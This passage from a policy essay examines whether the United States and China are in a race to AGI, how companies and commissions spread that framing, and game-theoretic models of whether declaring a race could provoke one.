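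Advocates most often reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain of that. They deny that anyone can be certain, think that American conduct affects the odds that China will race, and add that states might deter each other by threatening to sabotage reckless projects. This is a significant concession, because they offer little answer to somebody with strong evidence of a determined Chinese program. The strength of their case therefore depends heavily on what China is actually doing.

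Inspection is the other difficulty. Katzke and Futerman think outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work by its enormous data centers. They take their framework from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study how a technology's civilian uses complicate arms control. But in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that better algorithms could make the giant data centers unnecessary. Aschenbrenner's pessimism about treaties therefore has some support, but the case for racing requires him to come close to showing that every possible agreement would fail, and he has not done so.

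### A large lead and a moderate prize

Katzke and Futerman argue chiefly that the beliefs that make a race attractive also imply that it would be disastrous. But an official might hold only some of those beliefs. Such an official might think the United States can open a two-year lead and keep it, but expect the lead to bring a richer economy, better weapons and more leverage in negotiations, while leaving China's nuclear deterrent intact.

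The argument mostly doesn't apply to this official. China would have less reason to start a war, because its survival would not be at stake. A machine that cannot defeat China's forces probably cannot defeat America's either, and its operators would have less power over everyone else. If progress is also slower, engineers would have more time to learn to control the machine. In a footnote on gradual progress, Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would see a lead coming and could intervene, and that the gains would spread across borders. That is a good reason to doubt that the official could keep a two-year lead, but it does not show that the official's beliefs contradict each other.

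The official lacks a reason for a crash program. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of staying generally ahead in technology, and a moderate prize supports the older policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that without a decisive advantage, a race has no finish line and the loser can catch up. Mateusz, who wrote about the racing case for the research group Convergence Analysis, asks how the United States would use a lesser advantage. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A moderate prize might justify research grants and better security, but it is much harder to see how it justifies putting one goal ahead of cost.

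The official's moderate expectations would not necessarily make the program safe, either, because the risk of losing control depends on how fast the technology actually advances and the risk of war depends on what Beijing believes. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state that fears a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

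Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed, one that does not depend on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. She thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster race would shorten it. But her argument requires that rivals can follow one another's progress through published tests and visible computing power. Aschenbrenner's project would put the researchers in a sealed facility, so it might speed up progress while hiding it from rivals.

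### What would the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year, or two at most, before China. In this scenario, the United States shows off its AGI, Xi Jinping declares a national emergency, and China starts racing in earnest. The United States could hack Chinese AI programs on a massive scale, seek international approval for air strikes, sell or share the technology, or enjoy a year of very fast growth until China's own AGIs arrive.

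Gwern suspects that a government would drift into whichever of these was easiest. Gwern does not accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the AGI's workable plans may be the ones its owners have already refused to carry out. Gwern also thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project.

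Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal once it knows it has lost. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would give up its own superintelligence and accept safety rules. China might have no choice if the American lead were already decisive, but otherwise it could refuse, wait a year and have its own AGI. China would also find the promise hard to believe, because the United States could break it at will.

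Aschenbrenner cites the precedent of nuclear weapons, where the United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for a nonproliferation regime. The dates fit his argument badly. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, four years after the first Soviet test, and five countries had the bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The United States built that regime with the Soviet Union, which had already caught up.

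## Who spread the idea of an AGI race, and why?

American officials and companies began talking about an AI race with China around 2017, but for several years few of them meant a race to AGI. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race. Liu's account of that research, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, begins with a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial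 recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

Hardly anyone explained what winning would involve. The Intercept (2019) complained that victory was "completely undefined" and asked what the United States was supposed to beat China at. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, for most of those years people who talked about an AI race did not necessarily have world domination in mind.

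Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early exception. According to Transformer, *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Altman's warning came seven years before the commission asked Congress for an American project of the same name.

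### How AGI became the finish line

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, gave the idea of a race official standing in 2021. It warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, all of which a government could want without believing in AGI.

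In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Citing *WIRED*, Transformer traces the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers at the White House. Some of CSET's work was less alarmist. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* acknowledged that talk of an arms race "often outpaces the technological reality", while urging more attention to computing power.

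In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo traces the chip policy to AI safety researchers who wanted to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI and had noticed that governments could restrict computing hardware. Around 2021 and 2022, their concern narrowed to China. Triolo thinks the idea of a decisive strategic advantage changed in a similar way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked how open or closed AI development might produce such an advantage, and Washington turned it into something one of two superpowers would win.

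ChatGPT appeared a month after the chip controls. Transformer reports that key officials then grew much more worried about AGI, and that three beliefs became popular in policy circles: AGI was imminent, takeoff would be fast, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

The controls came before ChatGPT, so beliefs that spread after its release cannot explain them, though a few officials may have held those beliefs earlier. The Biden administration publicly emphasized military uses, such as supercomputers that could model weapons. By January 2025, however, Axios was reporting that every background conversation with Biden's senior team had come back to China.

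Some of the money behind these ideas came from people who feared AI itself. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also had financial and personal ties to AI companies, including an earlier $30 million grant to OpenAI. But a desire to sell more AI doesn't easily explain its support for work on China and chips.

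### What companies wanted from the race

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies invoked China to support very different things, as these examples from Liu's account show. The last column is based on each company's business, regardless of what its leaders believed.

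| Company | What it argued for by invoking China | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Defense contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Rejecting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests | Fewer rules for companies it invests in |
| OpenAI | Looser copyright rules and faster data center construction | Cheaper training data and more computing power |
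| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | Sales in China |

Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays made the fullest case for a government project, started a hedge fund soon after publishing them. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

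At first the companies mostly used competition with China as an argument against regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill among the proposals that opponents fought with this argument. More recently, companies have used it to ask for government support, including investment and subsidies. OpenAI argued that national security required a broader reading of fair use, the copyright exception under which it wanted to train models on other people's work. Its submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, and Transformer found that every policy proposal in the submission refers to China.

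Politicians in both parties had adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, testifying there, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The companies disagreed, however, about exporting chips to China. Anthropic's support for export controls follows from the belief that AGI will be decisive, because chips are what China needs most to catch up. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Trump's advisers leaned toward Nvidia's view. David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The administration later allowed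 some advanced chip sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that this is incoherent for a government that claims to put technological leadership first. Rendall and colleagues see the looser controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced.

Americans therefore kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. In 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could describe a contest for market share as well as one for AGI.

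### How much the lobbying record can show

Liu's account sets public statements, such as testimony, advertisements and policy submissions, beside contracts, grants, political donations and government appointments, and it quotes specialists on China. This is good evidence of who told the story of a race with China and what they stood to gain, but much weaker evidence that the story changed any particular decision. Palantir, for example, might have won its contracts without mentioning China. Because the account collects cases in which companies invoked China, it also leaves out companies that had the same interests but kept quiet.

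The article is not an independent check on the paper, because Liu wrote the article and co-wrote the paper, and Hashim, another co-author, edits Transformer. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. Liu still names Open Philanthropy among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking, so the funding does not seem to have protected the foundation.

Other scholars give companies a smaller role. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of academic and policy writing on the subject, attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits, who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Silicon Valley may have promoted the idea of a race, but many of the people who accepted it were already worried about China for other reasons.

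### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, makes a bolder claim in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, edited by Rangeley and Fairfax. The chapter argues that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and means to turn it into lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this fiction dangerous partly because it might be self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

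The most direct evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim would be influential people in China, such as officials, describing superintelligence as something their country must reach first, especially if they had done so before Americans did. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* finds that American success in AI has become a primary source of anxiety for Chinese strategists and has accelerated ambitious Chinese plans. But these strategists talk about catching up more than overtaking, and they are discussing military AI, not AGI. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said that they want to build AGI, but they were describing a goal for their companies rather than a contest between states.

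The phrase "US-associated" also makes the claim harder to refute than it should be, because it could cover a British researcher with an American grant or an allied official who had read an American report. A fair test would define the term before counting the speakers.

Even a complete count would not prove the story false, because a government racing in secret would have good reason to hide it. Americans could then be the only people telling the story even if it were true.

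### Do interested groups inflate the threat?

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to groups that exaggerated foreign threats in earlier rivalries. Those groups had privileged information and a narrow interest in competition. The comparison comes from the political scientist Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991), which is about why great powers pursue aggressive policies that end up hurting them. Snyder tested explanations against five cases, including the United States during the Cold War.

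The international relations scholar Robert Kelly explains Snyder's mechanism in Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* (2012). A few concentrated groups, typically the military and heavy industry, benefit from confrontation. They combine their demands through logrolling, each supporting what the others want in return for their support. Because the public would not willingly bear the risks, the groups justify these demands with stories about foreign enemies. The resulting policy is more belligerent than any of them intended. Leaders who repeat the stories for long enough start to believe them. Other countries also hear the stories and align against the country telling them, which makes the threat real.

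Parts of Snyder's account fit the AGI race well. The gains from a bigger Pentagon budget or a weaker safety law go to a few companies, while everyone shares the risks. Liu reports that many powerful people in Washington now treat the race as fact, which resembles Snyder's description of leaders coming to believe their own stories. A coalition could form at the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings technology executives and lawmakers together to counter China's influence. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told reporters in 2024 that China was racing to AGI, helped found the forum and later joined the State Department.

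Logrolling is harder to find. Anthropic and Nvidia cite the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies on chips, and Andreessen Horowitz fought safety rules supported by many people who worry about AI catastrophe. They share a slogan, but nobody has shown that they trade favors. Snyder also expected early industrializers such as the United States to resist this kind of capture, because they have too many interest groups for a few to dominate. Perhaps the American technology industry is an exception because it has so few leading AI companies.

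AI companies know more than outsiders about how close they are to AGI, so the public has to take much of what they say about timelines on trust. But they have no privileged information about the Chinese government's plans. Intelligence agencies do, and the official who looked into Altman's claim in 2017 did not believe it.

### Why people say it and whether it is true

Many of the people who talk about a race seem sincere. Biden's officials told reporters in private that beating China mattered most, though officials also use background briefings to get a message into the press. Rendall and colleagues accept that some speakers probably believe there is a race, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

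In 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but by 2025 The Cairo Review was describing him as a staunch proponent of winning one. In between, he had started a company that would benefit if chip controls held back its Chinese rivals. But AI had also advanced very quickly, as had Chinese developers, which might change the mind of someone with no commercial interest. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two explanations, and Amodei might not be able to either.

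A motive for making a claim makes the claim less informative, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing to AGI, and a defense contractor says that it is. If the contractor would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the official's estimate should rise only to about 22%. The same statement from a disinterested expert, who would make it 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, should raise the estimate from 20% to about 69%. The contractor's motive gives the official no reason to go below 20%.

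Whether China was racing to build AGI depends on what its government and companies were planning, funding and building. Critics cannot refute the claim of a race by showing that its promoters had a financial interest in it. Widespread agreement in Washington doesn't support the claim either, since many of the people who agree heard it from one another.

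## How could declaring a race create one?

A false claim can come true because people made it. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which a rumor that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton added that whoever started the rumor could then cite the failure as proof of having been right. The cause of an AGI race would be just as hard to establish. If China had a crash program in 2030, Americans who said in 2024 that China was racing would feel vindicated, but the program's existence would not show whether they had predicted it or helped to cause it.

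The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar process between states. When one country arms to protect itself, its neighbors cannot easily tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, so they feel less safe and arm too. Their response seems to confirm the first country's fears. Jervis's spiral model describes how this security dilemma escalates. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, add that the mere suspicion that a country may arm, for whatever purpose, makes others more likely to arm.

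Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised this problem early for AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They assessed the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of having one, including weaker safety precautions and a greater chance of conflict. A 2019 commentary in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for any country was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, not that the country would fall behind.

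Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies the argument to China. American AI companies tell US officials that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible advantage. Chinese leaders can hear this too. If they believe it, they must also believe that staying behind means permanent subjection, so they will try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether. US officials then treat China's efforts as proof that they were right and speed up, which gives China another reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

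### Four ways a declaration could matter

A declaration could convince a rival government that had thought of AI as a useful industrial technology that AGI is near and would be decisive, especially if it supposes that American officials have secret evidence. The rival could reach this conclusion without thinking the United States hostile, and the conclusion could be wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match something nobody can build.

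Declaring a race could also change what Chinese officials think the United States intends. They might already believe AGI is possible and assume that American companies are pursuing it for profit. A declaration would suggest that the US government wants it too, in order to get ahead of China.

A declaration helps anyone in the rival's government who already wanted a bigger program. A general or minister who has been losing budget arguments can now cite the American declaration. This can work even if the country's leader thinks the declaration is bluster, as long as seeming complacent would hurt the leader politically. In an anthology introduced by the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the war historian Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need does.

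Lastly, a declaration can commit the country that makes it. Officials who have promised to win a race have to ask for money, the money pays for data centers, and the companies that run the data centers lobby to keep them. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed would also have bound later governments. This is the slowest of the four effects and probably the most convincing to a rival, because the rival can see the data centers being built.

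### What has to be true

For a declaration to create a race, five things have to hold together:

- **The rival was not already racing.** *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage calling the story of a US-China race for dominance largely "a fiction", a claim that only the Chinese record can test. Werner accepts that raising the alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed and Washington lagged behind.
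- **The rival hears the declaration.** Governments make a lot of noise, and a recommendation from an advisory body may not reach anyone who matters.
- **The rival believes it.** Its leaders have to accept that AGI is worth racing for, or that the United States means to race, and ideally both.
- **The rival is able to respond.** Werner thinks China could train advanced models on older chips, though inefficiently, and could build on models that American companies give away.
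- **Racing is the rival's best reply.** It might do better to copy the leader, negotiate, or sabotage the leader's program.

An argument that depends on five conditions is less likely to hold than it sounds. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about one in three. That is still a large risk of starting an AGI race to take for the sake of publicity.

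The declaration could do harm even if some of these conditions failed. If China were already racing, an American declaration might speed it up. If China believed the declaration but could not catch up, it might try to undermine the United States instead. Werner worries that it would then try to disrupt the production of advanced chips, or even invade Taiwan, which makes most of them.

### A game in which words change the choice

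Game theory can show when the last condition holds. The numbers in the assurance game below are one country's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Two outcomes are stable, one where both countries hold back and one where both race. In either case, neither country would want to change its choice alone. Both countries prefer the first outcome, but which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

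Let q be one country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Restraint is better only if 4q > q + 2, which means q must exceed two-thirds.

Suppose China puts q, the chance that the United States holds back, at 0.8. Restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so China holds back. Then an American official announces a race, and China's estimate drops to 0.5. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so China races. The announcement changed China's estimate, but not its aims or either country's supply of chips and researchers. If American officials expected China to react this way, they would race too, and each country would get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back.

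A drop in q changes China's choice only if it crosses the threshold. A declaration that cut q from 0.95 to 0.7 would alarm China more than one that cut it from 0.7 to 0.6, but only the smaller drop would change its choice. Many declarations could therefore leave that choice unchanged before one had a large effect, so it is risky to infer from past calm that further declarations are safe.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2, which is greater than the 4q from holding back at every possible value of q. China would race whatever it expected the United States to do, so neither an American declaration nor American silence would change its choice.

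This is the best answer to the self-fulfilling argument, but it assumes that China already valued racing alone at 5. A declaration might have raised that value. With q still at 0.8, China would switch to racing once it valued racing alone at more than 3.5. An American who says that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world gives Beijing a reason to raise that value, whatever Beijing concludes about American intentions.

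### RAND's model and the case that words are irrelevant

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, built for RAND, that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

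Accelerating improves a country's odds of coming first by ½ − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the country gains g = (½ − x)(A − B). If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will lose c anyway, so accelerating leaves a country better off by g. If the rival is holding back, accelerating still gains the country g but causes a loss of c that would otherwise have been avoided. When g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is greater, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

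For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be a quarter, so that g is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If c is 30, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A country that accelerates always gains g, and it loses c only if its rival would otherwise have held back. If the probability of that is q, restraint is better when q exceeds g/c, which is again two-thirds.

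Despite its title, the RAND paper finds only that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think the advantage of coming first outweighs the risks of hurrying. Someone who thinks governments do see it that way can fairly say that worrying about declarations is a waste of time. On that view, China will race once it understands what AGI is worth, and Americans who avoid declaring a race only make it harder to raise money at home.

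Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends it, and both countries earn something from ordinary progress until then. Restraint can then hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, if a country earns more in the meantime by holding back than by accelerating alone. Suppose each country fixes its pace in advance, accelerating alone is worth a net 10 when AGI arrives, and restraint earns 2 more in each round without AGI. Restraint holds if the chance of AGI is 10% per round, but fails if it is 25%. So a declaration that convinced both governments AGI was close could start a race, even if neither changed its view of the other.

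That inference goes further than the model does. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks and benefits alike, so a declaration would reveal nothing new. They suggest that future work could add differing perceptions. They also assume that somebody will certainly build AGI and that the two countries' payoffs are symmetrical, though a country far behind its rival might see the game differently.

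Other writers disagree about which game describes the race mostly because they disagree about the size of the risk. Katzke and Futerman, who stress the dangers of war and loss of control, see an assurance game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, takes their side in its title. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the RAND model with bridging the two positions, and its own model allows the costs of a race to outweigh the benefits of winning. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds catastrophic risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

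Whether a declaration can start a race therefore depends largely on which game the two states are in. People who fear AGI itself tend to see a game in which declarations matter, while people who mainly fear losing tend to see one in which they don't. But the effect of an American declaration depends on how Chinese leaders see the game, and they may not see it as Americans do.

### How a few hawks can unravel restraint

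Two countries can end up in an arms race even if both would prefer that they both hold back. Jervis thought that arms races happened partly because leaders did not understand the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström showed in 2004 that leaders who understand it perfectly can still get caught in it.

In their model, each of two leaders decides whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get zero. Building has a cost that only the leader knows, because it depends on private matters such as political ambitions and other uses for the money. A leader who builds alone makes a small gain, μ, and a leader who doesn't build while the rival does suffers a large loss, d. Committed hawks, whose cost is below μ, will build whatever the rival does, but there may be very few of them. Everyone else would prefer that nobody built, but would build if the rival did.

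Suppose μ is 0.4, d is 10, and leaders' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5% of leaders are committed hawks. But a leader who sees a 5% chance of facing a hawk, and who would lose 10 if caught unarmed, will build if the cost is below 0.88. That covers 11% of leaders. The chance of facing an armed rival is now 11%, which leads more leaders to build, and the share who build rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. The leaders reason through all these steps before either has built anything. The race is certain, although 95% of leaders would have preferred mutual restraint.

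The chain continues only if each step draws in enough leaders to frighten the next group into joining. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition, which requires that, for every cost level, the share of leaders with costs at or below it be at least that cost divided by d. An even spread of costs satisfies it. If hardly any leaders had costs between 0.4 and 2, the 5% who are committed hawks would frighten almost nobody into joining them, and restraint would still be possible. The chain also depends on distrust on both sides, so it cannot run if everyone knows for certain what one of the governments wants.

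The model only partly supports the worry about declarations. It shows how a small rise in suspicion could lead to a race that almost nobody wants. An American declaration could cause that rise, or could damage a reputation for restraint that had kept the chain from starting. But where the multiplier condition holds, the race starts even without a declaration, so a declaration can't be blamed for it.

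Talk can even prevent the race. Baliga and Sjöström add a round of cheap talk, meaning messages that can be true or false without penalty. Both leaders announce at the same time whether they are a hawk or a dove. In their equilibrium, ordinary leaders say "dove" and mean it. The most aggressive leaders also say "dove", because they want the rival unarmed. Only moderately tough leaders say "hawk", because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. If both say "dove", usually neither builds. If both say "hawk", neither builds, because each has learned that the other is not one of the most aggressive leaders. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build.

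If committed hawks are rare enough, this exchange cuts the chance of a race from certainty to nearly zero. The model is a poor source of diplomatic advice, because it always has another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Still, the bad combination is a hawkish declaration from one side and a soothing reply from the other, which is an uncomfortable result. The model also leaves out changes over time, such as one country adjusting to what it sees the other build.

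### How a hawk's speech can start a conflict

Most of the Americans who declared an AGI race had no power to start one. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies someone in that position, called an extremist, who can only make public statements and loses nothing by making them. Everyone knows that a hawkish extremist wants the home country's leader to act aggressively and the rival to stay peaceful. Unlike the rival, the extremist also knows how reluctant that leader is to be aggressive.

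Whether the rival can ignore such a person depends on how each side responds to aggression. If being caught unprepared would hurt a side more than getting ahead would help it, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to aggression. Economists call actions that reinforce each other in this way strategic complements, and the assurance game has this structure.

Here the hawkish extremist's message works. Suppose a leader loses 10 if caught unarmed and gains 2 by arming alone, and leaders' costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 20. With no extremist, each leader arms 17% of the time. A home leader with a cost of 5 would not arm against a rival who arms that rarely, but would arm against one who arms half the time. The extremist makes a provocative speech exactly when the home leader is persuadable in this way. The rival knows that the extremist speaks only when it will work,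 concludes that the home country is about to arm, and arms too unless it is a dove that would not arm in any case. The home leader expects this and arms out of fear, so the speech proves correct even though it contained no information about weapons.

| | No extremist | Extremist stays quiet | Extremist provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the home country arms | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that the rival arms | 17% | 18% | 50% |

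In the middle column, the extremist's silence lets the rival rule out a persuadable leader. The remaining possible leaders are either peaceful or already determined to arm, a slightly more dangerous mix than before. Baliga and Sjöström compare this silence to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. In this example the extremist provokes only 13% of the time, but the chance that both countries arm rises from about 3% to about 9%. Both leaders are worse off than without the extremist, even when the home leader is a hawk.

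In the second case, aggression deters. One side backs down when it expects the other to be tough, because the gain from getting ahead is larger than the loss from being caught behind. A hawk's speech has no effect here, because anything that made the rival more likely to arm would also make the home leader more likely to back down, and the hawk wants neither. The hawk would therefore always choose the least alarming message, whatever the home leader was like, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Only a pacifist can have an effect, by emboldening the rival so that the home leader backs down.

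An AI race could resemble either case. If coming second means subjugation, as in the AGI story, aggression by one side should provoke aggression by the other. If a follower can cheaply copy the leader's models, being behind is tolerable, and China might let the United States pay to develop them first. Baliga and Sjöström find that a hawk's message still works if there is a little doubt about how the rival will respond, but not if the rival is very likely to back down. People had the same disagreement during the Cold War about whether a hard line would intimidate Moscow or provoke it.

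Real hawks only loosely resemble the model's extremist. The U.S.-China commission comes fairly close, because congressional leaders appoint its members and Beijing might think the members know how receptive Washington is. An essayist outside government is a worse match. Baliga and Sjöström show that when a speaker does not know the home leader's mind, the speech can lead the rival to arm while the home leader still holds back. The model also allows an equilibrium in which both governments ignore the extremist. That equilibrium disappears if the rival's leader gains enough popularity from answering a provocation with force, which is how a speech in Washington could most help hawks in Beijing.

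### Are words too cheap to matter?

A common objection is that governments discount what foreigners say. The assurance game can be used to calculate how much discounting would keep a declaration from changing China's choice. If China initially puts q, the probability that the United States will not race, at 0.8, it changes its choice only if q falls below two-thirds. By Bayes' rule, that happens only if China thinks a United States that will race is more than twice as likely to make the declaration as one that will not. For q to fall to 0.5, the declaration would have to be four times as likely.

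A hawkish advisory commission would probably recommend a race whether or not the government intended one, so its recommendation should barely change a rival's estimate of that intent. A president's request to Congress for $100 billion should change it more. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat every op-ed as a provocation, but it gives little reason to ignore what presidents say. Chinese analysts might also ask why a country that really meant to race would warn its rival, and conclude that the speaker wanted money or votes at home.

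The second objection is that if China reacts to the United States, it reacts to conduct rather than declarations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the spiral argument is about racing itself, which they say makes opponents more likely to race. Werner calls the American controls on chip exports a significant escalation and describes China's response, which included limits on exports of gallium and germanium and a $47.5 billion chip fund. China announced the fund in May 2024, six months before the commission called for a Manhattan Project. If the controls had already pushed China's estimate of q below two-thirds, the later declaration made no difference.

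Words probably still matter at least somewhat, because the same action can be interpreted in several ways. A chip ban might be meant to protect an industry, to slow a rival's weapons programs, or to keep the rival from ever reaching AGI. A Chinese official who later hears that the United States is racing to AGI has a reason to reinterpret the ban as part of that race. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the words from the effect of the controls, since each changes how Beijing understands the other.

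The third objection is that rivals read the laboratories' papers anyway. Werner largely agrees about the technology. Methods leak, Meta was publishing models close to the best available, and Chinese laboratories probably knew nearly as much as American ones about how to build such models. Chinese researchers hardly needed a declaration to learn that AGI was worth attempting, since American companies had been saying for years that they were attempting it. But papers on training methods do not reveal whether the American government intends to pay for a crash program. Their readers are also mostly engineers, whereas politicians would decide whether to start a Chinese crash program, and they are much more likely to hear about a speech by an American president.

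## Was China racing to AGI when Americans began to say so?

When the U.S.-China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, China was already spending heavily on AI, and the head of at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had said the company meant to build AGI. Neither fact proves that China was racing, because governments support many industries without pursuing them regardless of cost, and a company can have ambitions its government does not share. The argument that declaring a race starts one is about the Chinese government changing its mind, so Beijing's intentions matter most, but much of the evidence people cite concerns provinces, research institutes or companies.

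The most reliable evidence dates from before November 2024, because anything Beijing did later could be partly a response to what Americans were saying. Most assessments come from 2025 and early 2026, but they are still useful. If nobody could find a crash program in early 2026, there probably wasn't one in 2024.

### What a Chinese crash program would look like

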